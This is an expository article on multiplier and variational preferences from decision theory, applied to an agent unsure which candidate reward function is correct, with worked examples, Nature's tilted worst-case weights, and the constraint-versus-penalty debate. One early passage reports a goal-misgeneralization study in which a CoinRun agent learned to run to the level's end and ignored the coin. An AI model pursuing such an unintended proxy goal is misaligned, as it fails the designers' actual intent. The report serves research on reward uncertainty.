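# Multiplier and Variational Preferences: Penalized Robustness Around a Reference Reward

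## Background: uncertain rewards, worst cases and relative entropy

Multiplier preferences are a rule for making decisions from a best guess that the decision maker does not fully trust. The rule scores each option by its expected value under unfavourable probabilities, and penalizes moving those probabilities away from the best guess. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent formulated it in 2001 for decision makers who doubt their own models of the economy. It belongs to the wider family of variational preferences, which allow any convex penalty. The same mathematics applies to an artificial agent that is unsure which reward function (the rule that assigns a number to what it does) is correct.

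Suppose such an agent has two readings of its reward after training. Both fit all the training data, but they disagree in a new situation. A bold policy earns 10 if reading 1 is right and −10 if reading 2 is right. A cautious policy earns 4 either way. The evidence favours reading 1, so the agent gives it probability 0.8 and gives reading 2 probability 0.2. The two readings are the agent's candidate rewards, and the probabilities are its reference weights, written q.

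Real training runs produce this kind of ambiguity. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward. When the coin was moved to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, because the two goals could earn different rewards in those levels. A designer who writes the reward by hand faces a similar difficulty. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the training scenarios they had in mind, and infers from it a distribution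 over true rewards.

### Averaging and guarding against the worst

The simplest way to use such a distribution is to average over it. The bold policy has expected reward 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 and the cautious one has 4, so the agent chooses the bold one. A policy's value is linear in the reward function, so averaging over candidate rewards is equivalent to planning with their mean. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, a 2018 paper on combining separately designed rewards, uses this method for simplicity and acknowledges that it ignores reward uncertainty during planning.

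Averaging does well when one policy can satisfy all the candidates. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) extracted two reward hypotheses from the game *CoinRun*, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and built a "prudent" agent that maximized their average. It collected the coin in 65.42% of test levels, against 59.13% for a standard agent, 55.50% for a baseline that only moved right, and 71.70% for an agent that a human had told which hypothesis was correct. The algorithm is proprietary, so these are the developers' own figures. The average is a sensible target here because an agent can often collect the coin and still reach the end of the level.

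Maximizing the average reward is riskier when the candidate reward functions disagree. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, has an experiment with six reward functions, weighted 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, each with a narrow peak along its own curve. The peaks coincide in some regions and separate in others. Where all six are well apart, the single action with the highest average reward lies on the curve of the function weighted 0.3 and earns almost nothing under the other five.

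The maxmin rule ignores the weights and chooses the option whose worst value over a fixed set of models or rewards is highest. Here the worst value is −10 for the bold policy and 4 for the cautious one, so the agent chooses the cautious policy. It would do so even if reading 2 had a probability of one in a million, as long as reading 2 stayed in the set. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, write the rule for a set of feasible reward functions as the maximum over policies of the minimum over rewards, and object that it leads to conservative policies. They prefer to minimize the largest regret, meaning the shortfall from the best policy under whichever reward turns out to be true. In the example, this also selects the cautious policy, whose largest regret is 6, compared with 14 for the bold one.

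The maxmin rule evaluates the whole policy against one reward function. Giving every action its own worst reward and then optimizing the result solves a different problem, and sometimes produces a much worse policy. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, a 2019 paper on entropy-regularized learning, tested this shortcut on choices among five actions with five randomly drawn reward functions. The shortcut achieved a normalized worst-case reward of 0.56, slightly below the 0.60 from choosing uniformly at random. It ignores the hedging that a mixture of actions provides when different actions do badly under different reward functions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions a worst case per state and a worst case per trajectory as alternative ways to plan cautiously, and the choice between them matters for the same reason.

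### Rewards in the place of states

Economists state the theory for uncertainty about the world. In the standard set-up, given by Strzalecki (2007) in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, one of a set of states will turn out to be true, and the decision maker must first choose an "act", which specifies what follows in every state. Here, each candidate reward is a state, each policy is an act, and u(i) is the policy's expected return if candidate i is the right reward. The bold policy is then the act (10, −10) and the cautious policy is the act (4, 4).

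This departs slightly from the usual setup, because the value of an outcome varies from state to state while the outcome itself stays fixed. Statistical decision theory already allows this. In the textbook chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent let utility depend on the unknown parameter, and regard this as arguably shorthand for a fuller model in which the parameter affects some later prize.

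The translation requires the candidate rewards to share a scale and a zero. Adding 20 to every policy's reward under reading 2 does not change how that reading alone ranks the policies, and the bold policy still has the higher expected reward by the same margin of 2. But the acts are now (10, 10) for the bold policy and (4, 24) for the other, so the maxmin rule switches to the bold policy.

### Relative entropy

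To steer between the two rules, the agent needs a measure of how far a set of probabilities p has moved from q. Relative entropy, or KL divergence, is the expected log ratio of the two, taken under p:

KL(p||q) = Σ p(i) log( p(i) / q(i) ).

With natural logarithms, the divergence KL(p||q) of an even split p = (0.5, 0.5) from q = (0.8, 0.2) is 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.223. If p instead puts all its weight on reading 2, the divergence is log 5, or about 1.609. The divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the even split and (0.8, 0.2) gives a different value, about 0.193. It is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1 gives −KL(p||q) = E_p[log(q/p)] ≤ E_p[q/p − 1] ≤ 0, where E_p is the average under p, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. If p gives any weight to a candidate that q excludes, the divergence is infinite.

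Multiplier preferences rank policies by

V(u) = min over p of { E_p[u] + θ KL(p||q) }, with θ > 0.

Strzalecki describes the minimization as a move by "Nature", an imagined opponent who picks p after the agent has picked its act. Nature tries to lower the agent's expected value, but each unit of relative entropy adds θ to the total it is minimizing. A high θ penalizes departures from q heavily, so θ measures how much the agent trusts the reference weights. Since relative entropy is a pure number, θ is in units of reward, and an agent whose rewards are all multiplied by ten needs a θ ten times as large to behave as before.

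### The variational formula

The minimization has a closed form:

min over p of { E_p[u] + θ KL(p||q) } = −θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)].

The result is much older than its use in economics. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) traces one form of it to Gibbs in 1902 and the dual form to Donsker and Varadhan in 1975. The proof takes a few lines, and the version here follows the one in *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors* (2025), with −u/θ in place of that paper's general function. Let Z = E_q[exp(−u/θ)], assume that it is finite, and define the tilted distribution

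t(i) = q(i) exp(−u(i)/θ) / Z.

For any p that stays within the support of q (the candidates to which q gives positive weight), log(p/t) = log(p/q) + u/θ + log Z. Average both sides under p and multiply by θ:

E_p[u] + θ KL(p||q) = −θ log Z + θ KL(p||t).

Only the last term depends on p. It is never negative and is zero only at p = t, so the minimum is −θ log Z and t is the unique minimizer. Any p that puts probability outside the support of q has an infinite penalty, so it cannot be a minimizer. *Information from coincidences* (2026) also notes this uniqueness when it states the principle.

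The tilted distribution multiplies each reference weight by a factor that grows exponentially as the candidate's value to the agent falls. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Hansen and Sargent borrow Bucklew's description of this as a statistical version of Murphy's law. The tilt depends on the policy under evaluation, so the tilted distribution does not represent a fixed belief about which candidate is true. It shifts weight towards whichever candidate would be worst for that policy.

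Both of the earlier rules are limiting cases. When θ is very large, exp(−u/θ) is close to 1 − u/θ, so −θ log Z approaches E_q[u], the expected reward. For small θ, let m be the lowest value of u on the support of q, and let w be the reference weight on the candidates where it occurs. Then Z lies between w exp(−m/θ) and exp(−m/θ), so V lies between m and m + θ log(1/w). As θ goes to 0, both bounds converge to m, the worst case. In this limit, the reference weights matter only in determining which candidates have positive weight.

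### The example worked through

The cautious policy earns 4 under both readings, so Nature gains nothing by moving away from q, and the policy is worth 4 at every θ. The bold policy's rewards under the two readings differ by 20, so the tilt multiplies the odds on reading 2, which start at 1 to 4, by exp(20/θ). At θ = 20 the multiplier is e, about 2.72, and the weight on reading 2 rises from 0.2 to about 0.40. The rest of the calculation follows, with rounded figures.

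| θ | Nature's weight on reading 2 | Expected reward at Nature's weights | Penalty Nature pays | Value of the bold policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 4.57 | 0.74 | 5.31 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 1.91 | 2.18 | 4.09 |
| 10 | 0.65 | −2.98 | 4.74 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 0.93 | −8.63 | 6.33 | −2.31 |

The value of the bold policy rises above 4 near θ = 19.2. An agent choosing between the two policies picks the bold one when θ is above that threshold and the cautious one when it is below. The penalty is part of the policy's score, so at θ = 20 the agent acts as though the bold policy were worth 4.09, even though its expected reward under Nature's weights is only 1.91. The 4.09 is the effective reward, which is the agent's value for the uncertain return after adjusting for uncertainty.

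The sharp switch depends on there being only two options. Many learning agents can randomize, and a policy that is bold with probability a earns 4 + 6a on average under reading 1 and 4 − 14a under reading 2. If Nature must choose its weights before the agent's random draw, the best a is about 0.027 × θ, until it reaches 1 near θ = 37. At θ = 20 the agent is then bold a little over half the time, and the mixture is worth about 4.56, more than either pure policy. Nature's weight on reading 2 stays at 0.3 throughout this range, because at that weight the two policies have the same expected reward and the agent is willing to mix them. Hansen and Sargent work through a related case in their chapter, a choice between two statistical models with many decision rules available. As θ goes to 0 there, the worst-case probability of the first model falls from 0.51 to a limit of 0.22. The worst case therefore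 need not put all the probability on the worst model, at least when the agent can hedge.

### A second penalty, on the agent's own behaviour

Reinforcement learning uses a similar penalty, but applies it to the agent's own policy. The KL-regularized objective is expected reward minus β KL(π||π0), where π is the policy that the agent is learning, π0 is a reference policy, often a pretrained model, and β is the penalty per unit of divergence from π0. For a single choice of action, the variational formula with its signs reversed gives the best policy, π(a) proportional to π0(a) exp(r(a)/β), and the best attainable score, β log E_π0[exp(r/β)]. In statistical learning theory, the "Gibbs posterior" in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) similarly minimizes expected loss plus KL/λ, with 1/λ in place of β. In the two-reading example, let π0 be an even split between bold and cautious,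 and take reading 1 as the reward. At β = 6 the agent then chooses the bold policy with probability 0.73, a calculation that does not use reading 2.

From here on, θ is the coefficient on the penalty for Nature changing the weights on candidate rewards, and β is the coefficient on the penalty for the agent changing its policy. Hansen and Sargent write ξ for the first coefficient and use θ for the unknown parameter, and some papers on regularized learning write 1/β where we write β, so formulas from these sources need converting.

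The dispute is about how to interpret the formulas, not the algebra. One can read θ as a measure of doubt about the reference weights. But the right-hand side of the formula is also an ordinary expectation under q of a more sharply curved utility, so one can instead conclude that the agent is simply risk-averse. The β penalty can likewise be read as an implicit guard against errors in the reward or as Bayesian updating with π0 as the prior. It is also not obvious what evidence would justify a particular choice of q or π0, or a particular value of θ or β. And since Nature can only reweight candidates to which q already gives some probability, it is unclear how much these methods help an agent whose true reward is not among them.

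## The view that the penalty expresses doubt about a reference model

Hansen and Sargent use the penalty to describe a decision maker who has one good model but does not fully trust it. The model fits her data, but the data are finite, so many other models would fit about as well. She suspects that her model is wrong somewhere but cannot say where. If she could, she would correct it, or write down the rival model and give it a probability. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) call her model the approximating model and surround it with a set of models that she never writes down and that are statistically hard to distinguish from it. She wants a decision that works reasonably well under all of them. On this reading, θ measures her trust in the model, and the utility function still describes her attitude to risk.

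In the two-reading example, the reference weights q serve as the approximating model. The agent thinks 0.8 and 0.2 are about right, but worries about policies that do badly if those weights are somewhat off.

### From control engineering to economics

Control theorists developed the mathematics first. Jacobson in 1973 and Whittle in 1981 studied control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and added extra aversion to risk to the objective. They showed that the same control law solves a game against an opponent who disturbs the system and is penalized for doing so.

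Gilboa and Schmeidler started from axioms about choice instead. Expected utility theory requires that mixing two acts with the same third act never changes their ranking. In 1989 they kept this requirement only for third acts that give the same outcome in every state. The resulting decision maker's preferences determine a unique convex set of priors, and she maximizes her lowest expected utility over that set. The theory treats the set as a fact about her preferences and includes no method for constructing it, so an economist who wants to apply the theory has to supply one.

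Hansen and Sargent derived the set of priors from a single model and a single number. They published the economic version in 2001, in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty*. A longer paper with Gauhar Turmuhambetova and Noah Williams went through several drafts before a journal published it in 2006. One of those drafts, *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002), interprets the perturbed models of control theory as the multiple priors of Gilboa and Schmeidler.

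### The game against Nature

Hansen and colleagues treat Nature's malevolence as a tool for finding where a plan is fragile. The decision maker does this by working out which nearby model would hurt the plan most.

A likelihood ratio, m(i) = p(i)/q(i), describes each of Nature's models p relative to the reference q. A plan's expected value under p and the relative entropy are then both averages under the reference, E_q[m u] and E_q[m log m]. For the bold policy at θ = 20, Nature's ratios are about 0.74 on reading 1 and 2.02 on reading 2, and their average under q is 1 because the probabilities in p sum to 1.

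This notation is most useful when events unfold over time. Let m_{t+1} be the ratio by which Nature distorts the probabilities of the next step, and let M_t be the product of all the ratios up to time t, starting from 1. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, Nature minimizes

E Σ δ^t M_t { u_t + δ θ E_t[m_{t+1} log m_{t+1}] },

where E is the expectation under the reference model and E_t is the same expectation given what has happened by time t. Each step's distortion costs θ times its relative entropy, weighted by how likely Nature's own model makes the history that leads to it.

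Discounting the entropy makes the decision maker's doubt last. If the undiscounted total had to be finite, the long-run averages that hold under the reference would also hold under every alternative, so any difference between the models would be temporary. *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (LPH and TJS, 2016), lecture slides that Hansen and Sargent signed with their initials, adds that Nature would use up its entropy budget early and the concern for robustness would fade. With discounting, Nature may choose models that a finite record of data might not expose, though an infinite one would.

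Suppose a plan gains s for each unit of a normal random shock with mean 0 and variance 1. If Nature moves the mean to h, the plan's expected value changes by sh, and Nature incurs a penalty of θh²/2 because the relative entropy between the two distributions is h²/2. Nature's best choice is h = −s/θ, which lowers the plan's score by s²/(2θ). A plan with no exposure to the shock loses nothing. In the continuous-time version, Nature makes this choice at every instant. It can shift the drift of the process but not its volatility, because even a very short stretch of continuous data would reveal a change in volatility. The shift can depend on the current state, so the alternatives include models with feedback and serial correlation that the reference model omits.

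The worst-case model is therefore an output of the analysis, and nobody has to list it in advance. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, show how it enters a decision when the dynamics are linear and the objective is quadratic. The decision maker first solves her problem as though she knew the future, exactly as she would if she trusted her model. She then fills in the unknown future with forecasts from the worst-case model in place of her own. The same paper explains what makes such a rule robust, namely that it limits how fast performance can deteriorate as the misspecification grows. For the static rule this follows from the definition of V. Since V is a minimum over all p,

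E_p[u] ≥ V(u) − θ KL(p||q) for every p.

At θ = 20, the bold policy has a V of about 4.09. If the true weights are at distance 0.05 from q, its expected reward is at least about 4.09 − 20 × 0.05 = 3.09. This guaranteed minimum falls by θ for each unit of distance.

### A price or a boundary

Constraint preferences use the same ingredients but limit the distance of p from q instead of penalizing it. They rank options by the minimum expected utility over all p within a fixed relative-entropy distance η of q. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, with a ball around q as the set of priors.

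For a given policy, Nature's constrained problem has a Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the worst expected reward falls as the budget η rises. If θ equals that multiplier, the penalized and constrained rules give the policy the same worst-case weights. At θ = 20, Nature moves the weights for the bold policy a distance of about 0.109 from q, so the natural comparison is with a ball of that radius.

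| Rule | The same for every policy | Different for each policy | Value of bold | Value of cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | Price of 20 | Distance Nature moves: 0.109 for bold, 0 for cautious | 4.09 | 4 |
| Constraint | Radius of 0.109 | Implied price: 20 for bold, 0 for cautious | 1.91 | 4 |

An agent using the multiplier rule accepts the bold policy, and one using the constraint rule rejects it, although both evaluate it at the same weights. Their scores differ by 2.18 because only the multiplier rule counts the penalty on Nature's choice of weights. Under the constraint rule, the agent accepts the bold policy only if the ball's radius is below about 0.028. At that radius, the weight on reading 2 can reach 0.3, which lowers the bold policy's expected reward to 4.

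The Lagrange multiplier theorem links the solutions of the two problems. Hansen and colleagues prove that a plan that solves the constraint problem also solves the penalty problem for some θ. To go the other way, from a θ to a radius, they assume that the value of the game does not depend on who moves first. The example shows why they need this assumption. If the agent can only be bold or cautious, the value of the game at θ = 20 is 4.09 when the agent commits first and 4.56 when Nature does. The assumption fails, and the bold policy is optimal at this θ but not at the corresponding radius.

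Letting the agent randomize restores the link between the two rules. The game is then worth 4.56 whether the agent or nature moves first. Nature's weights are (0.7, 0.3), at distance 0.028 from q, and the agent's best mixture also solves the constraint problem with radius 0.028, as the theorem implies. But the two rules still rank the options differently. With that radius, the constraint rule scores the mixture, the bold policy and the cautious policy all at 4, while the multiplier rule scores them 4.56, 4.09 and 4.

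When the condition on the order of moves holds, the robust choice is also what an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would choose if she believed the worst-case model. This is true of the mixture, because at weights (0.7, 0.3) every option earns 4 and none beats it. It is not true of the bold policy in the two-option problem. That policy earns 1.91 at its own worst-case weights, and someone who held those beliefs would choose the cautious option.

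### Decisions that unfold over time

The multiplier rule extends easily to many periods. If W_t is the value of a plan from time t on, then

W_t = u_t − δ θ log E_t[exp(−W_{t+1}/θ)].

Each step applies the static formula, with the same θ, to the value of what comes next. W_t rises whenever W_{t+1} rises, so if the decision maker will prefer a plan at a later date whatever happens in between, she also prefers it now and has no reason to abandon it halfway.

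Constraint preferences are harder to extend. *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) responds to a criticism by Zengjing Chen and Larry Epstein, and by Epstein and Martin Schneider. They argued that a decision maker who fixes an entropy ball at date zero and later returns to the same set of models will change her mind.

A small extension of the example, without discounting, shows the problem. The radius stays at 0.109, but there is now a signal that arrives with reference probability 0.1 and is independent of which reading is right. The agent gets 4 if no signal arrives, and otherwise chooses between the bold policy and a certain −9. At the outset, the agent plans to be bold, because that plan is worth about 2.7 and the plan to take −9 only about 0.6. Under the plan to take −9, Nature uses the whole radius to make the signal more likely.

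When the signal arrives, the agent updates every model in the original set. One of these models gave the signal a probability of only 0.02, which uses 0.051 of the budget, and put all the weight on reading 2 if the signal arrived. This second distortion has size 1.609 but is weighted by the 0.02 probability, so it uses 0.032. The total of 0.083 is within the radius. Under this model the bold policy now earns −10, so the agent chooses the option that earns −9 after all.

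The reversal occurs because Nature chooses again after the signal and can now freely lower the signal's earlier probability. Hansen and Sargent trace the inconsistency to this freedom. Hansen and colleagues show that, for a sufficiently rare event, the date-zero constraint does not limit what Nature can do afterwards.

The critics propose capping entropy separately for each date and event, which gives the set of models a property that Epstein and Schneider call rectangularity. If a set lacks this property, they would enlarge it just enough to make it rectangular. Hansen and colleagues object that even the smallest such enlargement of an entropy ball is immense, because the original ball hardly restricts what follows rare events. The enlarged set would no longer express much of a belief.

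Their own solution is to carry the unspent part of the budget forward as a state variable, which they call continuation entropy. In the example, when the agent plans to be bold, Nature does most damage by raising the signal's probability to about 0.14 and leaving a budget of about 0.69 for distorting the readings if the signal arrives. If the agent holds Nature to that remaining budget after the signal arrives, the weight on reading 2 can reach about 0.75, the bold policy is worth about −4.9, and the agent keeps to its plan.

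This has a drawback, which Hansen and Sargent acknowledge. The figure of 0.69 comes from an optimization that accounted for the 4 the agent would have received without a signal. The agent's current preferences therefore depend on something that did not happen, and the agent must commit to a number it worked out earlier. Hansen and Sargent reply that a schedule of separate caps is also a commitment, and that neither theory explains why anyone would make one. They also compare continuation entropy to the stock of past consumption in habit models, which economists accept as part of a person's preferences.

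They consider the problem minor for applied work. They think it arises because the critics study only half of a two-player game, holding the plan fixed and letting only Nature optimize. When both players optimize and the order of moves does not matter, the outcome is the same whether the players commit at the start or choose afresh each period. This answers the worry that dynamic programming would break down, but it does not remove the dependence on events that never occurred. The multiplier rule avoids that dependence without any added structure.

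### Why charge a price

Convenience is a large part of the case for the penalty. With a constant θ, the decision maker does not have to track continuation entropy, and Hansen and Sargent note that this smaller problem gives the same decisions and distortions as the one that includes it.

A penalty also treats nearby models more sensibly than a boundary does. With a radius of 0.109, a weight of 0.40 on reading 2 is as admissible as the reference weight of 0.20, but a weight of 0.41 is excluded. Few people's doubts stop so abruptly. At θ = 20, Nature's penalty is about 0.6 for a weight of 0.3 on reading 2, about 2.1 for a weight of 0.4, and about 32 for a weight of 1. The further a model is from the reference, the more it has to lower expected reward before it affects the choice.

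In their 2016 slides, Hansen and Sargent call the constraint problem the one they are "really interested in", and the multiplier problem a useful step towards solving it. They fix θ, solve the multiplier problem, compute the relative entropy of the worst-case model, and try another θ if the result differs from the radius intended for the constraint. They prefer to reason about the radius because it relates directly to how easily two models can be told apart using data, which they measure with detection error probabilities. A value of θ means little unless one knows the utility function, the available plans and the reference model.

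### Does an implausible model drive the choice?

The economist Christopher Sims criticized this work in the year it appeared. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, he accepts worst-case analysis as a shortcut but not as an improvement on Bayesian decision theory. Worst-case rules violate the sure-thing principle, which requires that a comparison of two acts not depend on states in which they have the same result. If someone applies such a rule separately to each new choice, her choices may not fit any single set of beliefs, and she can end up accepting bets that together are certain to lose money.

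The multiplier rule has this weakness too. Suppose the agent holds the bold policy's payoff, (10, −10), and its mirror image, (−10, 10), so that the total is 0 under either reading. At θ = 20 it values the first alone at 4.09 and the second alone at −7.30. If it judges each offer separately, it will sell the first for 4.1 and then pay 7.2 to be rid of the second, for a certain loss of 3.1. An agent that evaluates its whole position would refuse the first sale, so the loss depends on judging each offer separately, as in the case Sims describes.

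Sims recommends looking at the beliefs that a worst-case analysis implies, and discarding the result if they make no sense. *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area* (Kuester and Wieland, 2005) examined these beliefs for four models that the European Central Bank used for policy analysis. A policy that guarded against the worst of the four reduced expected performance only moderately, but the prior that would justify it to a Bayesian heavily favoured one of the models. The policy followed the maxmin rule over a fixed list of models, with no penalty for moving away from a reference.

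Hansen and Sargent's answer has to be pieced together from papers they wrote with other critics in mind. They share Sims's interest in the implied beliefs, and suggest examining the distortions that a robust rule implies, much as a Bayesian asks which prior would justify a given decision. They also argue that every approach chooses its family of models ad hoc, including standard Bayesian theory with its single prior. The relative entropy penalty is meant to limit the influence of far-fetched models, since it is large for models that the data would easily have ruled out.

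The penalty stops an improbable model from determining the choice merely by being in the set, but a sufficiently bad outcome under that model can still do so. Suppose reading 2 has a reference probability of one in a million. The maxmin rule still rejects the bold policy because of it, while under the multiplier rule at θ = 20 the policy's value is only a few hundred-thousandths below 10. But Nature's weight on a reading grows exponentially with the loss. If the bold policy earned −250 under reading 2, its value would fall below 4 and the agent would be cautious. An agent that maximized expected reward would be cautious only if the loss were about six million.

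Sims was more concerned about the opposite failure. He expected robust analysis to cover a narrow and technically convenient range of departures, produce results close to those of the central model, and give its users a false sense of having dealt with uncertainty. His example was monetary policy, where the robust-control papers of the time examined what would happen if the coefficients of a log-linear model were somewhat wrong. They left out the zero lower bound on interest rates, the possibility that inflation has lasting effects on output, and the possibility that a deflationary spiral could escape the central bank's control. He also doubted that the worst-case approach was easier to compute, and cited work by Glenn Rudebusch that put explicit probabilities on several kinds of model uncertainty in models of similar size.

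The defence is weaker here. Hansen and colleagues point out that one parameter generates a large set of alternatives with rich dynamics, most of which nobody would have thought to write down, but all of them reweight events that the reference model already allows. If the reference model has no lower bound on interest rates, shifting the mean of its shocks will not introduce one. Hansen and Sargent (2016) later had the decision maker add specific parametric alternatives to the baseline, along with the unspecified models close to each of them. This widens the set considerably, but someone has to think of the specific alternatives first.

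## Variational preferences: what a general penalty assumes about choice

Hansen and Sargent chose relative entropy partly for convenience, which leaves open whose choices a penalty of this kind can describe. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) answered this in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*. They listed conditions on how a person ranks acts and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as though Nature faced some convex penalty c(p) for moving the probabilities to p. They call c an index of ambiguity aversion, where ambiguity means uncertainty without known odds.

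### The axioms, applied to policies

Their setting comes from Anscombe and Aumann. In each state, an act gives a lottery with known odds, rather than a definite prize as in earlier accounts of choice. This makes it easy to mix acts. An even mixture of acts f and g gives, in each state, a fair coin toss between their lotteries in that state. The utility of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes, so an even mixture of the bold policy (10, −10) and the cautious policy (4, 4) has utilities (7, −3). A constant act gives the same lottery in every state.

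When the states are candidate rewards, a mixture of two policies is a policy that chooses which one to follow by a coin toss at the start, and a constant act is a policy with the same expected return under every candidate. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, a 2026 paper on statistics, similarly restates the axioms for rankings of loss functions, which are much like rewards with the sign reversed.

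The first axiom requires a complete and transitive ranking that does not treat all acts as equally good. An agent must be able to compare any two policies, however much the candidates differ on them, and the comparison cannot depend on which other policies are available. Minimizing the largest regret violates this last condition. It selects the cautious policy when the only alternative is the bold one. If a reckless policy that earns 30 under reading 1 and −40 under reading 2 is also available, the largest regrets become 20 for bold, 26 for cautious and 44 for reckless, so the agent switches to bold because of an option it does not take.

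Monotonicity requires that if f is at least as good as g in every state, then f ranks at least as high. For policies, "at least as good in every state" means that f's expected return is at least as high as g's under every candidate, which makes sense only if the candidates share a scale. An agent that ranks policies by their mean return minus a multiple of the variance across candidates can violate monotonicity, as a later example shows.

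Continuity rules out sudden reversals of preference as the odds in a mixture change. If the agent strictly prefers f to g, it still does when there is a small enough chance that a terrible policy will replace f. An absolute veto for one candidate ("never do anything that reading 2 forbids, whatever the gain") violates continuity.

Under the uncertainty aversion axiom, an agent that is indifferent between f and g must like any mixture of them at least as much, since mixing can hedge. The gain from randomizing between the bold and cautious policies also comes from hedging. The axiom is doubtful as a description of people. *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019) cites several experiments whose subjects are rarely averse to uncertainty in every kind of bet. A designer who wants a cautious agent may still choose to impose the axiom.

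The remaining axiom, weak certainty independence, applies when two acts f and g are each mixed with the same constant act x in the same proportion. Replacing x with another constant act y in both mixtures must not change their ranking. For example, suppose someone cancels an agent's run with a known probability, and cancellation pays a fixed amount under every candidate. The size of that payment must not affect which policy the agent prefers.

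These axioms hold if and only if some utility function u and cost c represent the ranking by

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }.

The penalty can take any value from zero to infinity, and its minimum is zero, so a constant act is worth exactly its utility. It is convex, so the penalty on a mixture of two probability distributions is at most the same mixture of their penalties. It is also lower semicontinuous, so it cannot jump upwards at the limit of a sequence, which ensures that Nature's problem has a solution. If utility is unbounded, only one penalty represents a given ranking once the scale of u is fixed.

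### Changing the stakes

Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence requires that mixing two acts with a constant act never changes their ranking. Weak certainty independence relaxes this by letting the ranking depend on the proportion in the mixture.

The difference shows in a choice between an act worth (20, −20) and a sure 8. Mixing each option half-and-half with a sure 0 gives (10, −10) and 4, and mixing each half-and-half with a sure 30 gives (25, 5) and 19. In the table below, the maxmin agent considers every weight on reading 2 from 0.1 to 0.4, and the multiplier agent has θ = 20 and the usual reference weights.

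| Comparison | Maxmin values | Multiplier values |
|---|---|---|
| (20, −20) against 8, unmixed | 4 against 8 | 3.54 against 8 |
| (10, −10) against 4, mixed with 0 | 2 against 4 | 4.09 against 4 |
| (25, 5) against 19, mixed with 30 | 17 against 19 | 19.09 against 19 |

The maxmin agent prefers the sure amount in all three rows, as certainty independence requires. The multiplier agent ranks the pair the same way in the last two rows, as the weak axiom requires, but reverses its choice when the stakes double. Doubling the stakes doubles what Nature gains from a given shift of weight but leaves the entropy penalty for that shift unchanged. Under the maxmin rule, the penalty for every shift is zero or infinite, so changing the stakes does not affect which shifts Nature makes.

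Xue (2012), in *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, describes the same effect in terms of distance. The multiplier rule gives each act the same value as a constraint rule whose relative-entropy radius depends on the act. The radius grows with the stakes, so the agent considers distributions further from the reference when more is at stake. At θ = 20, the radius is about 0.026 for (10, −10) and about 0.116 for (20, −20).

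This has an odd consequence when an agent repeats a task over many episodes. Suppose the same reading is right in every episode, and the agent gets no feedback and cannot randomize. At θ = 20, being bold in one episode adds 4.09 to the total value, slightly more than the 4 from being cautious. Being bold in two adds 3.54 in total, less than the 8 from being cautious in both. The agent is therefore bold in exactly one episode, whether there are two or a hundred. An agent that maximized expected reward would be bold in all of them, and the maxmin agent in none. The multiplier agent tolerates a roughly fixed total exposure to the wrong reading, so its choice in each episode depends on how the designer groups episodes.

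Cancellation raises a similar problem. If there is an even chance that someone will cancel the run, leaving a return of 0, a multiplier agent that averages this chance into its returns compares (10, −10) with 4 and plans to be bold. If it then learns that the run will go ahead, it compares (20, −20) with 8 and becomes cautious. The recursive form of the multiplier rule avoids this reversal by valuing the run before accounting for the chance of cancellation, so the agent plans to be cautious from the start. The axioms for a single choice do not settle which calculation is right.

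### One formula, several costs

Many familiar rules are special cases of the variational formula, each with its own penalty. The table shows five of them applied to the bold policy, with q = (0.8, 0.2) and θ = 20 where needed.

| Cost c(p) | Resulting rule | Value of bold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 at q, infinite elsewhere | Expected reward | 6 |
| 0 for weights of 0.1 to 0.4 on reading 2, infinite elsewhere | Maxmin | 2 |
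| θ KL(p\|\|q) | Multiplier | 4.09 |
| (θ/2) Σ (p(i) − q(i))² / q(i) | Mean-variance, within limits | 4.40 |
| θ times the smallest KL(p\|\|q′) over a set of references q′ | Multiplier with several references | 1.69 |

Strzalecki later found axioms that single out the entropy cost from the rest.

The sum in the fourth row is the chi-squared divergence, also called the relative Gini index. *Variational representation of preferences under ambiguity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2004), an earlier working paper, lists the mean-variance preferences of Markowitz and Tobin among the special cases, and this cost produces them. Nature's best response is p(i) = q(i)(1 − (u(i) − m)/θ), where m is the mean of u under q, and substituting it gives

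V(u) = m − Var_q(u)/(2θ).

The bold policy has a mean of 6 and a variance of 64, so its value is 6 − 64/40 = 4.4. The formula holds only if no candidate gives a reward more than θ above the mean, because Nature's weight on such a candidate would be negative.

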